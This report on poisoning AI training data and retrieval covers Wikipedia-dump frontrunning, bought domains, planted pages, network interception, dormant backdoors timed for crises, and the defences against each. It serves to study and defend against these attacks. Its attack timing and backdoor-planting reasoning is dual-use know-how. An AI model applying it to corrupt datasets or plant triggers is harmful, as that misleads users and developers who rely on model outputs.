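The researchers made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this at that scale. They also chose the best offset after seeing the results, although an attacker could probably have found a good one from earlier dumps. But they allowed the attacker only one attempt per article, and a real attacker could keep restoring a deleted change until the dump copied the article.

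The 6.5% is better read as the success rate of each edit than as a forecast of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could corrupt. Getting 250 poisoned articles into a dump, the number of documents that worked for Souly and colleagues, would take about 3,850 edits. English Wikipedia received about 174,000 edits on one day in March 2026, so the attack would equal about 2% of a day's edits. Editors might well notice so many similar changes. An attacker who wants to change only a few articles runs much less risk of being noticed.

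The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable than English. The estimated success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so their copying times are easier to predict. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, so each poisoned article matters more.

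### Two ways to defeat the timing

The first defence that Carlini and colleagues propose is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker would then know the day an article will be copied but not the hour, and would have to keep the false text in place throughout the dump to be sure it was copied. The researchers estimate that editors take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism. If the dump takes 24 hours, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 10.5% chance of being present when its article is copied, so the defence protects about 89.5% of articles.

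The 10.5% is more fairly compared with the 32% of edits that would survive for an hour, which suggests that random order would cut the attacker's success by about two-thirds. The original attack's lower success rate of 6.5% isn't comparable, because it comes from the cautious method described above. The average of 2.5 hours may be too low. By the paper's figures, about one reversion in ten takes more than a day, and those alone would add at least 2.4 hours to the average.

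The second defence is to hold each copy for a while before releasing it and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. The corrections must come from trusted editors, because otherwise an attacker could delete legitimate text during the same period.

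A day may not be enough to catch less obvious errors. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) counted 467 million edits across all Wikimedia sites that someone later undid by restoring an earlier version of the page. Only 55% of these reversals came within 48 hours and 70% within 30 days, while 13% took more than a year. The count covers every kind of edit, not just vandalism. On some small Wiktionaries, more than 99% of the reversals came in a later month than the edit, which looks more like bulk maintenance than a response to attackers. Still, the figures show that a wrong edit can last much longer than typical vandalism if nobody is watching the page.

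Neither defence works against a false statement that editors believe. Attackers could also choose articles that few people read, or languages with few moderators.

### How Wikimedia supplies its data now

Since the study, Wikimedia has gone from two database dumps a month to one. Wikimedia Phabricator, where its engineers track their work, confirms that the dumps used to run on the 1st and 20th. Wikimedia dropped the second run in January 2026, according to Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). It didn't announce the change beforehand, and volunteers whose programs relied on the 20 January dump complained when it didn't appear.

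A frontrunning attacker now gets 12 chances a year instead of 24. But each dump stays current for a whole month, so any poison in it reaches everyone who downloads the latest dump that month.

Wikimedia also began publishing a new set of files. The old system built its files by having programs work through the articles. In the new system, each edit produces a record that usually reaches a central store within about an hour, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* explains. Wikimedia then compares the store with its main databases, checking recent edits every day and the full history every month. These checks find edits that are missing or that the system copied incorrectly, so they would not catch a false statement that someone actually added to Wikipedia.

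Each day, Wikimedia uses the central store to update a table of every page's current version, and it produces the new files from that table, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. If the monthly files take all their articles from this table at one moment, the old formula no longer applies. An attacker would need to know when the table stops accepting edits for that month's files, rather than predict a separate time for each article. Wikimedia's design notes don't include that time, though an attacker might be able to work it out from past files.

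Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* lists the old text dumps as deprecated and recommends the new files. But Wikimedia's engineers say they have no plans to remove one of the old files, pages-articles, which contains the current text of articles and is probably the most convenient one for training a language model. They don't say whether the old system still copies articles in order of ID, so it's unclear whether the 2022 attack would still work on that file.

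These notes include nothing about random order or a holding period. However, one of the new files contains every version of every page, so a developer could add its own holding period, for example by taking the latest version of each article that had survived for 30 days. The text would be a month out of date, but that matters little for a model that won't reach the public for many months.

Large customers can also get the data through Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service. One of its feeds supplies bulk copies on a schedule the customer chooses, another returns the latest version of any single article, and a third streams every change as it happens. An outsider can't look up a customer's private schedule, so frontrunning would be harder. The live feeds deliver both vandalism and its repair as soon as each appears, so whether the false version reaches a model depends on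 when the customer takes its own training copy.

### Attack windows compared

The routes differ in how precisely the attacker has to time the change and how long the change can stay in place:

| Route | When the change must be in place | How long it can stay there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought domain | Whenever a developer downloads the listed content | As long as the attacker renews the domain |
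| Wikipedia snapshot | When the copy is due | Usually minutes, sometimes days or longer |
| General crawl | When the crawler visits, on a day the attacker may not know | Indefinitely on the attacker's own site, or until a moderator acts elsewhere |
| Search index | When the search crawler visits | In the index, until the crawler returns after a repair |
| Live fetch | When the AI system opens the page for a user | Until someone repairs the page |
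| Network position | When a request crosses the attacker's equipment | Until the attacker loses access or the site encrypts its traffic |

Split-view poisoning suits an attacker with little skill because buying a domain requires almost no timing. The attacker only has to buy the domain after its owner lets it lapse and before somebody else does.

A general crawl is harder to poison with a short-lived edit. Common Crawl's June 2026 collection ran from 2 to 18 June. If the crawler visits a page once, at a random time in those 17 days, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 0.6% chance of being live when the crawler arrives. The crawler may also skip the page. An attacker who owns a website can leave the malicious page up, so unpredictable crawling mainly protects sites whose moderators remove bad content. Carlini and colleagues point out that a general crawl has no trusted editors whose corrections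 a curator could wait for, so holding the copy for review would help much less than it does with Wikipedia.

A search index stores a small snapshot of each page. If the search crawler visits while the false text is present, the index can keep that text after an editor has repaired the page. A live fetch retrieves only the current version. The attacker can't know when a stranger will ask the relevant question, so a five-minute edit is nearly useless against live fetches unless the page is very popular. An attacker is better off keeping a false page online permanently or using cloaking.

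An attacker who can intercept network traffic doesn't need to guess when the request will come, because their equipment can wait for it and alter only that reply. But the attacker can lose this access without warning, as StormBamboo did when the internet provider cut it off.

### How long an attack takes to work

An attack through training data has no effect until the developer releases the finished model. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 with pre-training data that ended in December 2023, so even the newest text took about seven months to reach users. Some developers also use old datasets. Carlini and colleagues found that people were still downloading image datasets more than ten years old, so an attack could take effect long after the attacker had lost interest.

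The attacker usually doesn't know which training run will use the data, or whether any will. Suppose each new model has a 20% chance of being trained on enough of the planted pages, independently of the others. Over five models, the attacker has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. That may be enough for someone who wants to cause damage somewhere. A state that needs to affect the model a rival's army will be using next spring has only a 20% chance, or less if later training weakens the effect.

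On the retrieval path, the delay can be less than a day. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Germain says he spent only 20 minutes on his hoax about the hot-dog contest. The chatbots began repeating it less than 24 hours after he published the page. This was one test on a subject nobody else had written about, and a false page about a well-known subject might take far longer to rank or might never appear. But it shows that an attacker can sometimes write a page in response to a news event and affect chatbots' answers by the next day.

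### When to use a hidden capability

An attacker with a hidden capability must also decide when to use it, because using it may reveal it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a simple model of this choice. The paper covers conventional hacking, such as exploiting a secret flaw in an enemy's software, and does not discuss AI or data poisoning.

In their model, time passes in steps of, say, a year. Each year the attacker sees the current stakes, s, which are what the attacker would gain by acting now. The attacker doesn't know the stakes in future years but knows how likely each level is. Four other quantities matter:

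- S, or stealth, is the probability that the capability will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- P, or persistence, is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it.
- w is the discount factor. If w is 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today.
- V is the value of having the capability, counting all its possible future uses.

If the attacker uses the capability now, they gain s and may still have the capability next year, so the total is s + wSV. If they wait, they gain nothing now but are more likely to keep it, so the total is wPV. Using it is at least as good as waiting when

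s + wSV ≥ wPV

and subtracting wSV from both sides gives the rule

s ≥ wV(P − S)

The right-hand side is the cost of using the capability now. P − S is how much its use lowers the chance of still having it next year, and wV is what it would be worth then. Axelrod and Iliev don't print the rule in this form. They compare the value of different thresholds instead, where a threshold T means that the attacker acts only when the stakes are at least T. The value of the capability under such a policy is

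V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S))

where p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year and G is the average gain when they do.

Suppose a roll of a die sets the stakes each year, so that every value from 1 to 6 is equally likely, with w = 0.9 and P = 0.8. For S = 0.2 and a threshold of 3, p is 2/3 and G is 4.5, so V is about 4.7. The cost of using the capability is then 0.9 × 4.7 × 0.6, or about 2.5. The attacker should wait when the stakes are 1 or 2 and act when they are 3 or more, which agrees with the threshold. The next table shows how stealth changes the best policy:

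| Stealth, S | Value, V | Cost of use, wV(P − S) | Act when the stakes are at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 0 | 1 |

When S is 0.8, using the capability doesn't make it any more likely to be lost, so the attacker should use it every year. Greater persistence gives the attacker more reason to wait, because a capability that will last if unused is worth saving for a better occasion.

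Waiting also pays off more when a few rare events matter far more than the rest. If the six equally likely stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with S still at 0.2, the best policy is to wait for 16 or 32. The attacker then acts in one year out of three on average, instead of two out of three. Axelrod and Iliev think international politics is more like this, while the stakes for a criminal with stolen credit card details hardly change from year to year, so the criminal should act at once and keep going. The same reasoning fits scammers who plant false support numbers for chatbots to find, since a victim's money is worth the same in any month.

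The paper applies the model to four cases. One is Stuxnet, which was probably hard to keep in reserve because it depended on four unknown software flaws that somebody might fix, but was stealthy enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Under the model, such a capability is best used early, and Stuxnet's makers apparently did use it early. In another case, China cut off exports of rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need, during a 2010 dispute with Japan over a detained ship's captain. China could probably have kept this power for many years, but using it openly led other countries to invest in their own supplies. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for a more serious dispute.

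Four cases are weak evidence for the model, because their stealth, persistence and stakes were judged after the outcomes were known. A response on a University of Kent blog objected that using the model means guessing some probabilities and then trying to "measure some unmeasurables". That is a good reason not to use it to predict the date of an attack, but it is still useful for working out whether a change in the attacker's circumstances should lead them to attack sooner or later.

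### Poison planted for a later crisis

Hershkovitz warns of dormant poisoning, in which an attacker plants something long before a crisis and leaves it inactive until then. Hershkovitz adds that the possibility alone leaves defenders unsure whether a model or dataset is clean. A backdoor seems well suited to this because it does nothing until its trigger appears.

In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, a state should save a backdoor for a crisis only if its persistence is high. Ordinary software flaws can have high persistence. They cite a study of two web browsers in which others independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the known flaws within three years. A backdoor in a language model also has to survive changes that are unrelated to detection and outside its maker's control.

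The most likely of these is that the victim switches to a newer model. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the victim will still be using the same model a year later, and a 50% chance that any replacement will have learned the same backdoor from the same planted pages. Persistence is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. If the developer's new filters remove those pages, it falls to 0.3. With the die-roll stakes and a stealth of 0.2, an attacker with a persistence of 0.65 should wait only when the stakes are 1, and an attacker with a persistence of 0.3 should never wait. Frequent replacement therefore protects the victim, but it also gives the attacker a reason to use the backdoor early, on something less important than a crisis.

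Old data can carry a backdoor into new models even after the attacker's pages have disappeared from the web. Common Crawl's past archives and Wikipedia's past dumps may still contain those pages, and a developer that trains on them could reintroduce the backdoor without knowing it.

Further training of the same model could also weaken the backdoor. Experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues gave conflicting evidence on this, and neither group tracked a backdoor through years of updates, so any estimate of how long one lasts is a guess.

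The trigger may also go out of date. The attacker has to choose it when planting the data, perhaps years before the crisis, and can't use the name of an operation or piece of equipment that doesn't exist yet. A date can serve as a trigger only if the system gives the model the current date. A secret phrase is more flexible, but somebody has to get it into the right model's input during the crisis.

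The attacker also cannot be sure that the backdoor exists. Someone who planted pages on the web knows only that a developer may have collected them, whereas Axelrod and Iliev assume that the attacker knows what they have. The attacker could test a public chatbot by typing the trigger, but this would leave the trigger in the company's records and might not show how a version customised for a government would behave. Military planners are unlikely to rely heavily on a weapon that has an even chance of not existing.

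A dormant website is probably more dependable. An attacker could run an honest reference site for years while it built up a good reputation with search engines, then change a few pages when a crisis began. Until then, the site would contain nothing false for anyone to find. A system that fetched the pages live would get the false version immediately, whichever AI model it was using. There is also likely to be a data void around a new event in its early hours. Using the site this way would probably ruin its reputation, so it has low stealth, but it has high persistence because it can sit unused for years. Under Axelrod and Iliev's model, the best strategy for a resource with this combination is to wait until the stakes are high.

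This weakens the sceptics' argument from the lack of documented attacks. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be saving a capability for something bigger. The warning applies to a state with a durable capability that it can use only once. It applies much less to criminals, who have no reason to wait.

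## Whether integrity checks can close the routes

Some people think better checks can make open web data trustworthy enough for most uses. Others think that high-stakes systems, such as those that write military software or advise doctors, should use only vetted sources.

Supporters of open data argue that nobody could vet trillions of tokens page by page, that a system reading only approved sites will miss new information, and that a short list of trusted sources shows attackers where to concentrate. Supporters of vetting reply that a check can show only that data hasn't changed, so it can't catch an attacker who wrote the original page. There is also no trusted copy of the web to compare new pages with. Carlini and colleagues, who proposed some of the checks, concede this for general crawls such as Common Crawl's, and call any decision about which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best".

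### What a hash proves

To protect the volunteer's screenshot, a dataset's maintainer downloads it and computes its fingerprint with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The maintainer publishes the fingerprint next to the image's address and caption. Two years later, a developer downloads whatever the server at that address sends, computes its fingerprint and discards the file if the two don't match. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If someone has bought the lapsed domain and replaced the screenshot with another picture, the developer will therefore detect the change and discard the file.

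A matching hash proves that the developer has the same file the maintainer had, but not that the screenshot was accurate. If the attacker already controlled the page when the maintainer listed it, the attacker's version is the one that matches the hash. A hash of a Wikipedia snapshot likewise guarantees that every developer gets the same articles, including any that an attacker edited just before the copy.

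A hash also can't detect changes made before the maintainer downloaded the file used to compute it. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so the hashes its maintainers added later presumably describe a later download and would miss any image replaced before then.

Hashes are useless if download tools ignore them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes when Carlini and colleagues studied them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could check them. After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B published SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the researchers added an optional hash check to img2dataset. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC came out in 2023, after the first version of the paper, and still had no hashes.

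The check can also discard a lot of usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the files from 2018. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available. Most of those changes were probably innocent, since resizing, cropping or re-encoding a picture changes its hash. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of about 2,600 images in this dataset, so the check would discard roughly 700 images for each one the attacker could have controlled. A developer with billions of images to choose from may accept that loss, but a researcher who needs this particular dataset probably won't.

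A perceptual hash is a looser fingerprint, based on what an image looks like instead of the exact contents of its file. A resized copy usually gets the same or a similar fingerprint, so a developer could keep many of the 1.8 million changed images. COYO-700M supplies perceptual hashes. They tolerate such changes because many different files share a fingerprint, but this also lets an attacker make small adjustments to a poisoned image until its fingerprint matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would do little to prevent the attack.

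Strict hashes work even less well for web pages than for images, because adverts, dates and comments change all the time. When an AI system retrieves a page, there is usually no earlier hash to compare it with.

Hashes work much better on files that nobody should change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers re-hash their stored training data periodically, keep it on storage that doesn't allow overwriting, and require more than one person to approve any change. An intruder who altered the data after collection would then have trouble hiding the change, unless they could replace the hashes too. These checks would not catch a page that was already false when the crawler collected it.

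### Checking certificates from several places

Encryption already prevents most tampering with pages in transit, so the main weakness is a certificate that an authority has issued to the wrong person. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, recently made such certificates harder to get. Its *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), which passed with no votes against, requires certificate authorities to repeat many of their domain-control checks from several places on the internet. The ballot cites attacks on two cryptocurrency services, KLAYswap and Celer Bridge, in which attackers diverted internet routes to get false certificates and impersonate encrypted websites. The attack that Birge-Lee and colleagues analysed in 2018 has therefore happened outside the laboratory, though not against an AI crawler.

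SwissSign, a certificate authority, lists the number of places as two from September 2025, three from March 2026, four from June 2026 and five from December 2026.

If an attacker announces the same block of addresses as the real owner, each network picks whichever route it prefers, so some of the authority's requests will probably still reach the real site. Sun and colleagues reported in 2020 that adding one extra location raised the chance of catching this kind of localised attack from 61% to 84%. If each location independently had a 39% chance of missing the attack, five locations would all miss it less than 1% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because an attacker can choose a position from which the false route reaches many locations at once.

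*F-PKI* (2021) raised an objection to this defence. Let's Encrypt had been checking from several places since February 2020, but an attacker could go to a less careful certificate authority, whose certificates browsers would also accept. A rule requiring all publicly trusted authorities to check from several places largely answers that objection.

The rule doesn't help when the attacker is so close to the site that every route passes through their equipment, as a national telecom operator may be. It also fails if the attacker announces a smaller block of addresses, which networks everywhere prefer. Signed records of which network may announce which addresses can stop many of these wider attacks. An attacker who has changed the domain's DNS records or bought the domain will pass the check from every location.

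### Public logs of certificates

Certificate transparency helps people discover false certificates that authorities have already issued. An authority sends an almost finished certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt to include in the final version. The logs link their entries with hashes, so a log's operator can't delete one without being detected. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without receipts, and domain owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

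This warns the owner only after the certificate exists, and only if somebody is watching the logs. The volunteer with a single web page probably isn't watching them. Even a prompt warning may come too late to protect a crawler, which fetches a page in seconds. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* give an authority 24 hours to investigate a reported problem. The authority must also revoke most certificates within 24 hours of getting evidence that its check of the domain was unreliable. But the rules don't require browsers or crawlers to check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. A developer could still use the logs to discard pages collected under a false certificate, provided the crawler recorded each page's certificate.

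The logs don't reveal tampering with unencrypted pages, because no certificate is involved. They also don't reveal the use of a site's stolen private key, because the attacker needs no new certificate. Nor do they show certificates issued from a private root, like the roots Secret Blizzard installed on its victims' computers.

Domain owners can reduce the risk by publishing a DNS record that names the authorities allowed to issue their certificates. In 2020, Sun and colleagues noted that the vast majority of domains had no such record, so an attacker could choose among several hundred authorities. From March 2027, authorities must also obey records that restrict certificate requests to a particular customer account.

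### Fetching the same page twice

A developer can check for interception by fetching a page through two unrelated networks and comparing the copies. This exposes a forged reply, a false DNS answer or a diverted route that affects only one of the networks. If the second request doesn't look like a crawler's, the comparison can also expose cloaking. The check misses any change made at the source. It also misses interception so close to the site that both requests cross the attacker's equipment.

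Comparing two copies of a page works best at the time of collection, before the site's owner edits it. If the attacker alters only a few requests, as the Great Cannon did, the second copy of an altered page will almost certainly be genuine, so it won't match the first.

Fetching every page twice would double the work, but fetching a sample again might be enough. If an attacker altered 250 pages and the developer fetched a random 1% of all pages again, the sample would have about a 92% chance of including at least one altered page. Recognising that page would be harder. For Common Crawl's June 2026 archive, the sample would contain 21 million pages. If one page in ten differed for an innocent reason, the developer would have 2.1 million mismatches to sort through.

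### Reputation, agreement and provenance

On the retrieval path, a system usually has to judge a page it has never seen. It can trust sites with a good reputation, which works against an attacker who has filled hundreds of new sites with the same claim, but works badly on sites where anyone can write. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* recalls that Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after finding an old joke on Reddit. Relying on reputation also helps an attacker who controls a trusted site, including one where the attacker has published honest pages for years in preparation for a crisis.

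Another option is to accept a claim only if several sources agree. This helps against an attacker who controls one trusted site, because the false account will stand out, but much less against someone who can plant it on many sites. In the WARP tests, planting the recommendation on three pages instead of one made agents more likely to mention it. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar rule for training data, accepting an image and caption only if they appear together on many websites. They acknowledge that an attacker could respond by poisoning more sites.

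Checking whether sources agree can also lead a system to reject correct information. Suppose the volunteer corrects a dangerous mistake in the installation guide. For the next few weeks, four old tutorials may still repeat the mistake and contradict the only correct page.

A system could count independent owners instead of pages. The Pravda network's 150 sites would then count as one source, but only because researchers have already linked them. A more careful attacker would register the sites separately and vary their wording to hide the connection.

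Provenance records help show which sources are connected. A useful record includes where each item came from, when the crawler collected it and what the developer did to it afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to record which model wrote any AI-generated training text. If investigators later expose a malicious domain, the developer can find every page that came from it and every model that trained on those pages. But provenance records don't help detect a false page from a trusted site, because its record will look normal.

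Combining these signals makes an attack harder because the attacker needs both a trusted site and other sources that agree with it. Gyevnár and colleagues' audit of datasets combined them.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Several recent defences try to remove planted texts after the search and before the model reads them. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) looks for texts that overlap unusually closely with the question and one another, since genuine texts tend to cover a subject more broadly. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) uses a small machine-learning detector that adds little to the cost of running the system. Both respond to attacks like the one by Zou and colleagues, in which each planted text contains a part written to match the question. An attacker who knows about such a filter can write less repetitive texts.

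*TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested a three-layer defence on the same collection of texts Zou and colleagues used. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1% over 100 questions when the attacker ignored it, but it did not hold up against an attacker who adapted to it.

The paper also reports other weaknesses in its defence. The design assumes that planted texts are a minority of what the system retrieves. The researchers had calculated a limit of 50%, but they measured limits of 21%, 25% and 56% on three collections. At 21%, an attacker needs to plant only two of the five retrieved texts, and a single planted text already succeeded 13% of the time. One layer searches again when the evidence looks suspicious, but it discarded sound evidence more often when there was no attack than when there was one. Agreement within the system's panel was highest where the attack succeeded 99% of the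 time, so treating agreement as a sign of accuracy would have made the defence worse.

This is only one defence, and a better design may resist an attacker who adapts to it. But the result is a good reason to distrust any low success rate measured against attacks designed before the defence existed.

### Auditing data and testing developers

Developers can also audit their training data for poison before using it. General filters have to recognise every kind of attack, so Banerjee and Aarne think it may be easier to start from a particular behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and search for the examples that could teach it. They also recommend research on data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to the training examples behind it. They know of no method that detects subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's harmless-looking output.

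One proposal is for the US government to pay expert teams to attack AI companies to test whether their defences work. The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools and showed that military networks and critical infrastructure were poorly protected. In the proposed exercises, intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' data stores. Specialist security firms would separately try to poison models, first with full access and knowledge of the defences, then with less of both.

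The plan would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in its second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The detailed results would be classified, but companies would share general lessons.

Banerjee and Aarne say they don't know how to test the poisoning of pre-training data this way. The poison has to survive every later stage of training, and a successful attack on a real model could force the developer to start again at enormous cost. They suggest using separate test systems but aren't confident these would be realistic enough. The exercises would therefore probably be more informative about break-ins than about pages planted on the open web.

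Certificate authorities must already follow the certificate rules if they want browsers to accept their certificates, but the measures for AI data are recommendations. Banerjee and Aarne want the US standards agency, NIST, to write voluntary standards. Hershkovitz goes further and says government agencies should require provenance and integrity controls while developers are still creating datasets and models. He wants users to know where data came from and how much confidence it deserves, and to have a plan for when that confidence fails. He doesn't expect the controls to produce perfect trust in data.

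### What vetted sources can protect

Restricting a system to vetted sources is most practical for retrieval. A hospital's assistant could search only medical databases, and a coding agent could install only software digitally signed by its maker. Even blocking user-written sites, a cruder measure, stopped the attack in the WARP tests.

Somebody still has to maintain the list of approved sites, because a site can be hacked, come under a government's control or lose its domain, and its place on the list then makes any false page it carries more persuasive. Vetted retrieval also does not stop attacks through training data, because the model that searches those medical databases was probably trained on the open web. It does make one kind of backdoor harder to use, since an attacker can no longer put the trigger on an ordinary web page for the system to find.

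Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check one another. This would help if an intruder had tampered with one company's model, but it would help less against planted web pages, because competing developers may have trained on the same pages.

Vetting is therefore most useful for narrow tasks where a mistake is costly and good sources already exist. It can't replace the open web for training a general model, and the available checks cover some routes much better than others:

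| Route of attack | Relevant check | Cost | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying a domain on a dataset's list | Cryptographic hash of each file | In CC-3M, 62% of the images still online | Files that were false before the hash |
| Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot | Random copying order, or a delay for corrections | Slower or older snapshots | Errors that editors don't notice |
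| Planting pages or comments for training | Filters, audits and provenance records | Lost sound data and extra storage | False text that looks normal |
| Planting pages for retrieval | Reputation, agreement or a vetted list | Missed or outdated information | Trusted sites under an attacker's control, and attackers who adapt |
| Cloaking | A second fetch that looks like an ordinary visitor's | Extra requests and many innocent mismatches | Attackers who recognise the second fetch |
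| Altering unencrypted traffic | Encryption, or fetching through two networks | Lost pages from sites without encryption, or extra requests | Interception close to an unencrypted site |
| Getting a false certificate | Domain checks from several places, and public logs | Slightly slower issuing, and someone to watch the logs | Attackers close to the site, and use before revocation |
| Breaking into a company that holds the data | Regular re-hashing, and approval by more than one person | Slower work | Intruders who can replace the hashes, and data that was false on arrival |
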